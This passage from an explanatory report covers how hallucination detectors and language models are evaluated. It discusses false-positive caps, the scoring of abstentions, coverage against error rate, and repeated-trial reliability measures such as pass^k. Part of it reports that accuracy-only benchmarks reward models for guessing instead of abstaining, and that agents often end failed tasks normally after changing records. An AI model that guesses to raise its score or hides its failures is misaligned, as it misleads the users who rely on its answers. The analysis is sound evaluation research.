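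The same study shows how misleading precision on a benchmark can be. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen on ICLR reviews in which a language model had planted errors, then tested it on NeurIPS reviews, about half of which had planted errors. It reached 87% precision and 85% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. At the real prevalence of 1.7%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of only about 10%. So most of the drop in precision from 87% to 7% comes from the lower prevalence, and the main remaining cause is the rise in the false-positive rate from about 13% to 22% on real reviews.

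A separate check gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews, inspected 200 of its flags and confirmed 11 (5.5%). Some of the other flags were on passages where the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review, and people could reasonably disagree about whether those flags are false positives.

### Scores that flag most of the text

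Many detectors treat a word as suspect when the model gave it a low probability. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) found that this flags far too much. The researchers divided 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 words and short phrases, labelled 15% of these as hallucinated, and tested five scores based on word probabilities. An earlier version of the paper gives precision and recall for each score, using probabilities from Llama 3 8B and the threshold with the highest F1. The false-positive rates in the last column are calculated from these figures and the prevalence.

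| Score | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 18% | 74% | about 60% |
| Entropy | 17% | 86% | about 74% |
| CCP | 15% | 100% | about 100% |
| SAR | 26% | 51% | about 26% |
| Focus | 38% | 66% | about 19% |

Likelihood uses the probability of the word itself, and entropy uses the spread of probabilities over all possible next words. Both flag most of the sound text. CCP, which had the best AUROC of the tested methods on MUCH, flags nearly everything here.

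One reason is that a correct statement can often continue in several ways. After "appearing in films such as", a model could correctly name any of an actress's films. Each title then has a fairly low probability, so the score rises even though every option is true. This is especially common with names. SAR gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning of the sentence, so it raises fewer false flags but also misses many hallucinated names. Focus concentrates on names and other keywords, and raises the scores of later words when earlier ones score high. It did best, but at this threshold an average biography would still get about 19 false flags and 12 correct ones.

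The false flags are partly due to the choice of threshold. When 15% of the phrases are hallucinations, a detector that flags every phrase has an F1 of 0.26, which is also the best F1 that CCP reached. Choosing the threshold by F1 can therefore select one that nobody would want to use. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags, but likelihood, entropy and CCP still wouldn't work well, because each had an AUROC of only 0.57 and so barely ranked hallucinations above sound text. These methods used probabilities from Llama, which hadn't written the biographies, and they might do better with probabilities from the model that wrote the text. Yeh and colleagues got broadly similar results with 16 other models, but none of those had written the biographies either.

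### How to cap the false-alarm rate

Instead of choosing a threshold by F1, a developer can choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate and derive the threshold from it. The usual method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of claims that people have already judged to be sound. The 950 sound claims from the company test could serve, although the developer would then need other claims to measure the result. The steps are:

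1. Run the detector on the calibration claims and store their scores.
2. For each new claim, count how many calibration claims have a score at least as high.
3. Compute the claim's p-value, *p* = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of calibration claims).
4. Flag the claim if its p-value is no higher than the chosen cap, α.

With 950 calibration claims and a cap of 1%, the detector flags a new claim if at most eight calibration claims score at least as high. A new sound claim that resembles the calibration claims is equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking of 951, so its chance of coming in the top nine and being flagged is 9/951, just under 1%. Statisticians call the required resemblance exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new claim in among the old ones would make no statistical difference.

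*GridAnchor* (2026) uses this method to check claims in messages between AI agents that run an energy system. It has separate calibration sets for six types of claim, such as voltage and storage claims, because typical scores differ between types. With a single pooled set, the average rate could stay under the cap while one type of claim had far more false flags than the others.

A cap of 1% per claim still allows a false flag in about 17% of answers, so the developer has to correct for testing many claims at once. The simplest correction divides the limit for the whole answer by the number of claims. To keep the chance of any false flag in a 20-claim answer below 5%, the detector tests each claim at 0.25%. This works even if the errors are clustered, but it needs a lot of calibration data. With 950 calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/951, or about 0.1%. In a 100-claim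 answer, the limit per claim would be 0.05%, so the detector could never flag anything.

*GridAnchor* uses a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of the *m* claims from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *q* × *i*/*m*, and flags the *i* claims with the smallest p-values. For 20 claims and *q* = 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest exceed their limits, the detector flags three claims.

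This procedure caps the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are mistaken. That is close to a cap on 1 minus precision, except that an answer without flags counts as having no mistakes. In an answer with no hallucinations, any flag is a false discovery, so the chance of a false alarm there is also at most 10%. However, *Beyond Validity* notes that the p-values aren't independent, because they share a calibration set. Claims in one answer may also be related. A stricter version divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 3.6 for 20 claims. It holds under any dependence between the p-values but catches fewer hallucinations.

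Combining several checks on one item creates the same problem. Kim and colleagues looked up each reference in three databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it caught 84% of the invented references but wrongly flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging only when all three lacked it cut the false-positive rate to 5% but also cut recall to 25%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use a rule between these two to combine hallucination scores. They compute a p-value from each of several scores for the same question, apply the stricter Benjamini–Hochberg limits, and flag the question if any p-value falls within its limit. With the false-positive rate at 10%, the combination caught between 72% and 90% of the questions that led to hallucinations. It beat each score used alone in all 12 dataset–model pairs, though in one pair by only 0.01 percentage points.

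Those results show that combining scores helps, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee. In a 2025 version of the paper, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli say their 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee, so they adjusted the limits by experiment to reach the 10% rate. The 2026 version also uses 1,000 calibration questions by default.

The size of the calibration set matters because the basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 950 independent calibration claims and a cap of 1%, about one developer in twenty would have a true false-positive rate above 1.5%. The company's 950 claims come from only 50 answers, so its risk is probably greater. The method of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli can instead guarantee, with a chosen high probability, that the cap holds for the developer's own calibration set, but only with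 enough data.

Even with a large calibration set, a detector can exceed its cap on false positives if new claims stop resembling the calibration claims. A change like GPT-5.1's jump from 41% to 76% on newer references would have this effect, and a new answering model or an update to the detector could too. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli mixed calibration questions from two datasets and found little change in performance, but this was a mild test because both datasets consisted of questions with known answers. Labelling mistakes in the calibration set are less of a threat to the cap. If annotators mistake a hallucination for a sound claim, it will tend to have a high score, which makes the detector flag fewer claims, so the cap still holds but recall falls.

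A cap on the false positive rate does not guarantee any level of recall. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet a 1% cap and catch about 1% of the hallucinations.

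## The case for counting abstentions

A detector can lower its false-positive rate by giving no verdict on difficult claims, just as an answering model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult questions. Leaving these abstentions out of the score makes both systems look better than they are, but counting them all as failures rewards guessing. Some researchers therefore want abstentions reported separately.

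### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is two points higher than the newer model's, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Leaving out the unanswered questions, as FActScore does with biographies, gives error rates of 54% for the newer model and 76% for o4-mini. Counting each refusal as correct, as Dentan and colleagues told their annotators to do, would make 74% of the newer model's replies acceptable and 25% of o4-mini's. Readers can work out any of these figures from the three rows, but if they saw only the accuracy, they would think the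 two models were much alike.

On a test scored by accuracy, a correct answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0. A model with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest that an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

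More knowledgeable models would need to guess less, but Kalai and colleagues expect the problem to persist because some questions have no answer a model could know. They also study models that have only learned to predict text, before any training as assistants. They show that such a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The result requires the model's probabilities to be well calibrated. Later training can break that calibration by teaching the model to abstain, but scoring by accuracy gives developers little reason to teach this.

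The paper has no experiment showing that accuracy scores cause models to guess more. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers trained three open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, by rewarding their answers. One version of each model earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, while another lost points for errors. On a test that penalised errors, the versions trained on plain accuracy did worse in all six comparisons, across two sets of questions. The incentive argument requires models to do better on the scoring they were trained for, as these did, though that result isn't surprising.

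### The penalty threshold

The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* × (1 + *L*) > *L*, so the best policy is to answer only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. This rule has the same form as the threshold for flagging claims, C_F / (C_F + C_M), because both compare the penalty for acting wrongly with the loss from failing to act.

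A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), then answering is worthwhile only when *p* is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this scale into the penalty scale. Kalai and colleagues prefer giving credit because it makes the threshold explicit. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

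The right penalty for an error depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, which suits a user who thinks an error is exactly as bad as a correct answer is good. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty better than none but not right for every case.

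### Stating the penalty in the question

When answering a question, a model can't take account of a penalty that exists only in the scoring software, so it has to guess whether the test rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose the "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring rule, as the instructions for a human exam often do. For a penalty of 3, the added text is "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a statement that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. With no penalty, the instruction is never to abstain and to make a best guess. A closed rubric is an ordinary question with no scoring rule.

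Instructions about abstaining can change which model ranks first. When the team ran SimpleQA without a stated rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When the models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first run because it declined questions that it could sometimes have guessed correctly.

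### Four models and one way of abstaining

The main experiment asks whether a developer who looks at the scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 the team put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique, which the paper calls a mitigation, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
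2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If they don't, it replies "I don't know".

The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check. Each cell below shows the baseline, then the score with the mitigation.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
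|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric and no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and the mitigation lowers it for every model. Gemini's accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. The second column applies a penalty of 1, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. Comparing the two columns shows that Gemini's wrong answers must have fallen from about 28% to 9%. The mitigation removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions but also removed 10 correct ones, which is a good trade whenever an error does more than about half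 as much harm as a correct answer does good.

With an open rubric, the mitigation improves the score for all four models at every penalty, including zero, where Gemini's score rises from 0.71 to 0.73. The contrast between 0.61 and 0.73 is the paper's main evidence for open rubrics, but it partly reflects a change in technique. When the rule forbids abstaining, the team uses a different prompt that picks the better of the two answers. Choosing between two guesses might have raised accuracy under the closed rubric too. The stated rule determines when the system abstains and when it picks its best guess, so a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to get a model that can abstain.

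The penalty columns show two separate effects. Deducting a point for each error is enough for the mitigation to beat the baseline, even under the closed rubric. Stating the penalty also raises the baseline scores, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, with no change except the added text.

At penalties of 3 and 9, the mitigation beats the baseline, but all four baseline scores are negative. A system that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them with a score of zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

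Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a closed rubric better reflects ordinary use. A person who asks about a lift's capacity expects the model to account for the danger of a wrong number. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but not whether it would choose a sensible one unprompted. The paper suggests that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each question could measure that, though someone would first have to decide how bad each error is.

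### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model might also abstain because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule for a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. After Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with that line in place, and by 5.5 points without it.

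The models' decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 50%, it shouldn't answer it at 75%, unless the stated threshold changes its confidence. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

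These are small models, and the four in the Nature experiment responded to the threshold much better. Larger models also did better in some of Moon's own tests. At the 75% threshold, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored above zero, while all 12 smaller versions scored below zero. The results still give a reason to test at several penalties, because a developer who published only the 91% could present it as caution even though it came almost entirely from a line about the format of the reply.

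The measured abstention rate also depends on how abstentions are identified. Moon used a language model to judge whether each reply answered the question, and compared this with a simple search for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence. Under the stated rule without the extra line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% gave no answer but did not say so there. For one reasoning model, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search counted 1%. Reports of an abstention rate should include the exact prompt and counting method.

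### Coverage and the error rate on decided cases

The penalty score combines two quantities that a developer can also report separately. Terven and colleagues define them from the number of correct answers *C*, the number of errors *E* and the total number of questions *N*:

coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

error rate on decided cases = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

Researchers often call the error rate on decided cases "selective risk". For a detector, *C* and *E* are its right and wrong verdicts, and *N* is the number of claims. The average penalty score then follows from the two quantities and the threshold *t*:

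score = coverage × (1 − error rate − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With the mitigation and a closed rubric, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 70% of the questions and got about 13% of those wrong. At a penalty of 1, where *t* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.70 × 0.37 / 0.5, or 0.52, as in the table. A model that answered every question and got 24% wrong would also score 0.52. Because the penalty score combines coverage and accuracy into one number, a reader who cares how often the system answers also needs the coverage.

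C. K. Chow set out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in a 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. It can be drawn as a curve, with coverage (the share of cases the system decides) on the horizontal axis and the error rate on decided cases on the vertical axis. At the right-hand end, the system decides every case, so the error rate is its ordinary one. As coverage decreases, the system drops its least certain cases first. If its confidence is informative, these cases contain more than their share of errors, and the error rate falls. The curve stays flat if the system's confidence is worthless, because it then drops right and wrong verdicts in equal proportion.

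Moon's small models show how steep the price can be. If they had to answer everything, about 53% of their answers would be wrong. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using labelled questions, and released only the answers above a threshold:

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% |
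| 90% | 4% | 11% |

The system had to withhold more than 90% of the answers it had been giving to cut its error rate from 29% to 11%. The conversion also depended on familiar questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another, fewer than 75% of the answers released at the 75% threshold were right.

An error rate means little when coverage is tiny. At a threshold of 85%, one filter tested by Terven and colleagues released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were correct, so its error rate was 0%. On 500 questions from another set, it released one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%. A system that never answers has no error rate, because the formula divides by zero. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), which tests ways of reducing hallucinations, reports a less extreme case. One method that first probes what a model knows made the model's answers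 much more precise, but the model often answered fewer than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts.

Some changes increase coverage and reduce the error rate together. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. Averaged over two thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate on released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. A developer can call this an improvement without deciding how heavily to penalize errors. But on the other set of questions, the selector's average penalty score stayed just below zero, so refusing every question would have been slightly better.

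More often one system has higher coverage and the other fewer errors. Fixing either coverage or the error rate makes them comparable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence scores for Qwen-7B on a multiple-choice science test, one based on word probabilities and the other obtained by having the model check its own answer. At 80% coverage, self-checking lowers the error rate from 37% to 27%. If at most 10% of the released answers may be wrong, it raises coverage from 1% to 46%. The second comparison matters more to a company that can't tolerate many errors, since the word-probability score would leave it with almost no answers to release. As with false-positive rates, developers should choose the fixed coverage or error rate before the test.

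### A detector that leaves 200 claims undecided

The same counting applies to the handbook assistant's 1,000 claims. A new detector gives no verdict on 200 of them, and 20 of those 200 are false. Among the other 800, it flags 28 false claims and 8 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims** | 28 | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| **Sound claims** | 8 | 762 | 180 | 950 |
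| **Total** | 36 | 764 | 200 | 1,000 |

The detector's precision is 28/36, or 78%. Its recall on decided claims is 28/30, or 93%, and it wrongly flags only 1% of the sound claims it decides. Ten of its 800 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of 1.25%. A developer could accurately publish all these figures, but the detector finds only 28 of the 50 false claims, so its recall over all false claims is 56%.

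The gap arises because the detector abstains more on false claims than on sound ones. Its coverage is 80% overall but only 60% on false claims, and multiplying that 60% by its 93% recall on decided claims gives 56% recall on all false claims. This is normal, since evidence is often hardest to find for false claims. The earlier detector, which decides every claim, has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The new one has higher recall on decided claims and higher precision (78% against 32%), yet it catches 17 fewer hallucinations.

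Publishing the coverage helps, but a reader who knows only that coverage is 80%, and that precision is 78% and recall 93% on decided claims, can't tell how many of the 200 undecided claims are false. Recall over all false claims would be 93% if none of them were false and 12% if all of them were. The developer therefore has to publish the six counts inside the table, or figures from which a reader can rebuild them. This requires people to label the undecided claims too, a step that is tempting to skip because these claims are often the slowest to check.

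A test can lose this information before anyone calculates a rate. *JointCQ* (2025), a system that extracts claims and writes search queries for them, uses a language model to compare each claim with the search results. To check that model, people labelled 50 claims per language as correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. The model agreed with them on 91.4% of the 93 verifiable claims. That figure excludes the unverifiable claims, on which the model might have abstained properly or guessed. The table needs a third row for claims that people can't settle either, because abstention is the right verdict on them.

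### What happens to an undecided claim

The value of abstentions depends on what the company does with the undecided claims. If its assistant displays them like any others, the detector has in effect passed them, and recall is 56%. If it hides or marks them along with the flagged claims, recall rises to 96%, but precision drops to 20% because 188 of the 236 hidden or marked claims are sound.

At the earlier costs of €2 for a false flag and €18 for a missed error, flagging the undecided claims and passing them happen to cost the same, €412 per 1,000 claims. This is because one in ten undecided claims is false, and 10% is the break-even probability at those costs. If a missed error costs only €4, passing the undecided claims costs €104 and flagging them costs €384.

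Abstaining becomes useful when a better check is available. Suppose a slower search settles any claim correctly for €1. Sending the 200 undecided claims there costs €200, and the detector's ten wrong verdicts cost €52, for a total of €252. That is less than the €412 for either simpler policy and the €280 for the detector that decides everything.

The costs also determine which claims to leave undecided. If C_R is the cost of the slower check and *p* the probability that a claim is a hallucination, abstaining is the cheapest choice when

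C_R / C_M < *p* < 1 − C_R / C_F

Here the range is 5.6% to 50%. The detector should pass claims below this range, flag those above it and send the rest to the slower check. If a check costs €1.80 or more, the range disappears and the detector should decide every claim itself.

This rule assumes that the detector abstains when it is uncertain, but some detectors abstain for other reasons. In the test of citation checkers by Kim and colleagues, bibtex-updater gave no verdict on 154 of 1,119 references because its databases held no matching record. Its false-positive rate was 5.1% with every reference counted and 5.6% on the references it decided, so abstaining didn't make its flags more reliable. A language model in the same test might abstain because, given the evidence, it puts the chance that the reference is real near 50%. A person can usefully check the reference in both cases, but the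 developer needs a larger database to fix missing records and a better detector to fix uncertain verdicts. Recording the reason for each abstention shows the developer which improvement is needed.

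## The case for repeating every test

Every figure for the handbook assistant's detector so far comes from a single run. If the developer ran the detector again on the same 1,000 claims, some verdicts would probably change, even if recall was 90% both times. Users normally see one run, so two people who ask the same question may get different warnings. El Filali and Bedar argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that a system that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong. On this view, developers should run every test item several times and publish both the average and how often the results agree.

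### Why two runs can differ

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one, using a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model draws at random according to its probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 language models as judges, found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

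Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a shared server, that order can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on that choice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives such effects as the likely reason its judge models still changed some verdicts at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

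A detector works in several steps, and results can vary at each one. The answering model may write a different answer each time. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same clinical questions to several models in three rounds. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 625, 655 and 595 sentences, which contained 570, 567 and 539 claims. If a language model splits the answer into claims, one run may treat "staff get 25 days of leave and can carry over five" as one claim and the next run as two. MUCH's rule-based splitter avoids this because it always cuts the same text in the same places.

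The evidence can change too, because search results differ from day to day and a model may write different queries or pick different passages. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran 70 prompts five times each. One model's label changed on 11 prompts, but the passage it cited changed on 23. Staff checking its verdicts would sometimes find the same label with a different justification.

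The last step, the verdict, can also vary between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on cases where its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. With a detector like this, a developer can tell in advance which verdicts might change if the test is repeated.

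Other detectors have randomness built in. Semantic entropy, for example, relies on three freshly sampled answers. If the answering model repeats its original answer 80% of the time, all three new answers match it in 51% of runs. The claim looks consistent in those runs and suspect in the rest.

Training also adds variation. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* trained its detector five times at each of two sizes, and one run at each size produced no usable output. Among the usable runs, the larger detector's average F1 was 3.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to 13.4, so the larger detector may not be better.

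To find out why a verdict changed between runs, a developer has to record the intermediate steps. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) ran a fact-checking system twice on the same claims and counted how often the final request to the judging model was identical in both runs. If the verdict changed but the request didn't, the judge caused the change, whereas if the request also differed, the search may have caused it. The developer also needs to record the model's version, because a silent update by the provider can look like random variation.

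A developer who wants to measure only the detector should store the answers and the list of claims, then repeat the later steps. If the answering model writes new answers each time, the same claim may not appear twice, and the developer can compare results only question by question.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers call one complete run on one test item a trial, and the pass rate is the share of trials that succeed, averaged over all items. Two other measures use the repeated trials differently:

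- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials on the same item succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all *k* trials on the same item succeed.

Chen and colleagues popularised pass@k in 2021 for models that write code, where a programmer can run several attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the right records in a database. An airline can't let its agent make several attempts at a customer's booking and keep only the one that works.

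Suppose a developer runs an item *n* times and *c* trials succeed. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for that item are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The figure for the whole test is the average over items. If four of an item's five trials succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. All ten sets contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 0.51 for pass^3. This method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky result raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

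### Two systems with the same average

Two systems can both have a pass rate of 70% even if one succeeds 70% of the time on every item and the other always succeeds on seven items in ten and always fails on the remaining three.

| | Pass rate | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every item succeeds 70% of the time** | 70% | 34% | 97% |
| **Seven items in ten always succeed** | 70% | 70% | 70% |

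These are the two extremes. If item *i* succeeds with probability θ*ᵢ* and the pass rate is *p*, pass^k is the average of θ*ᵢ^k* and must lie between *p^k* and *p*. For two trials the relation is exact:

pass^2 = *p*² + variance of θ between items

Two systems with the same 70% pass rate can differ in how consistently they pass the same item. Their pass^2, the chance of passing an item on both of two trials, is 49% if every item has a 70% chance of passing each time, and 70% if the outcome on every item is fixed. One trial per item can't distinguish the two systems, however many items the test contains, but two trials per item can begin to.

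The same reasoning applies to a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. A steady detector gives the same verdict on a claim every time. An erratic one catches each false claim nine times in ten and flags each sound claim one time in ten, independently in each run. Over five runs on the handbook assistant's 1,000 claims, the expected results are:

| | Steady detector | Erratic detector |
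|---|---|---|
| **False claims caught in an average run** | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| **False claims caught in all five runs** | 45 | about 30 |
| **False claims caught at least once** | 45 | 50 |
| **Sound claims flagged in an average run** | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| **Sound claims flagged at least once** | 95 | about 389 |

The erratic detector catches only 59% of the false claims every time across the five runs. Its recall, false-positive rate and precision in an average run are the same as the steady detector's, but the two need different fixes. Running the steady detector again won't help because it will miss the same five claims, so the developer should find out what those claims have in common. Running the erratic detector again recovers nearly everything it missed, but each extra run also flags more sound claims.

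### Agents that succeed once but not every time

The largest set of repeated trials comes from Thinkingbox, a benchmark that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built from 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A language model plays the customer. Software then compares the company's database with the correct final state, so an agent fails if it changes the wrong record, whatever it tells the customer. The team ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Four of them show the pattern:

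| Model | Pass rate | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass rate, but Astra's result varied between trials on only 129 tasks, while Kimi's varied on 408. Kimi succeeded at least once on almost every task but could rarely be relied on to succeed again. Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models on pass rate and second on pass^20.

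A company that can recognise a failed attempt and undo it might prefer Kimi, since retries would eventually complete most tasks. But failures are hard to recognise. Across 12 models, 81% of failed trials ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records. For an agent that issues refunds without supervision, Astra looks like the safer choice, provided the company keeps it away from the kinds of task it always fails.

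For the pass^20 column, Li, Ko and colleagues raised each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 trials counts as 0.36. The unbiased estimator would count it as zero, because it gives credit only when all 20 trials succeed. This is why Kimi scores 17.6% even though it passed only 13.4% of tasks every time. Claude's 47.5% exactly matches the share of tasks it passed every time, so the column may mix two methods. Astra ranks second under either method.

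Some of the variation also comes from the simulated customer, which words the same request differently from trial to trial and may introduce errors. Two language models checked 19,390 of the customer's replies and flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Two people reviewed 60 of these flags, and each confirmed only about half. Real customers also word requests differently, so a company would want a test to include that variation. But details invented by the simulated customer could make an agent look less reliable than it is.

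*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) found a similar gap on 284 software engineering tasks with three trials each. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, had a pass rate of 43.5% but passed all three trials on 29.2% of tasks (its pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^3 would have been only 8%, so most of its successes came on tasks it could do reliably. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a language model marks each solution against a checklist and one changed mark can turn a pass into a fail.

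Stephan Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a more capable agent isn't automatically a more reliable one, so developers should measure reliability separately. The paper divides reliability into four parts: how consistent an agent is between identical runs, how robust it is when conditions change, how predictable its failures are, and how much harm they do. The pass^k score measures only consistent success, so it doesn't show whether an agent's failures on Thinkingbox were harmless delays or refunds to the wrong customer.

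### The same questions every day

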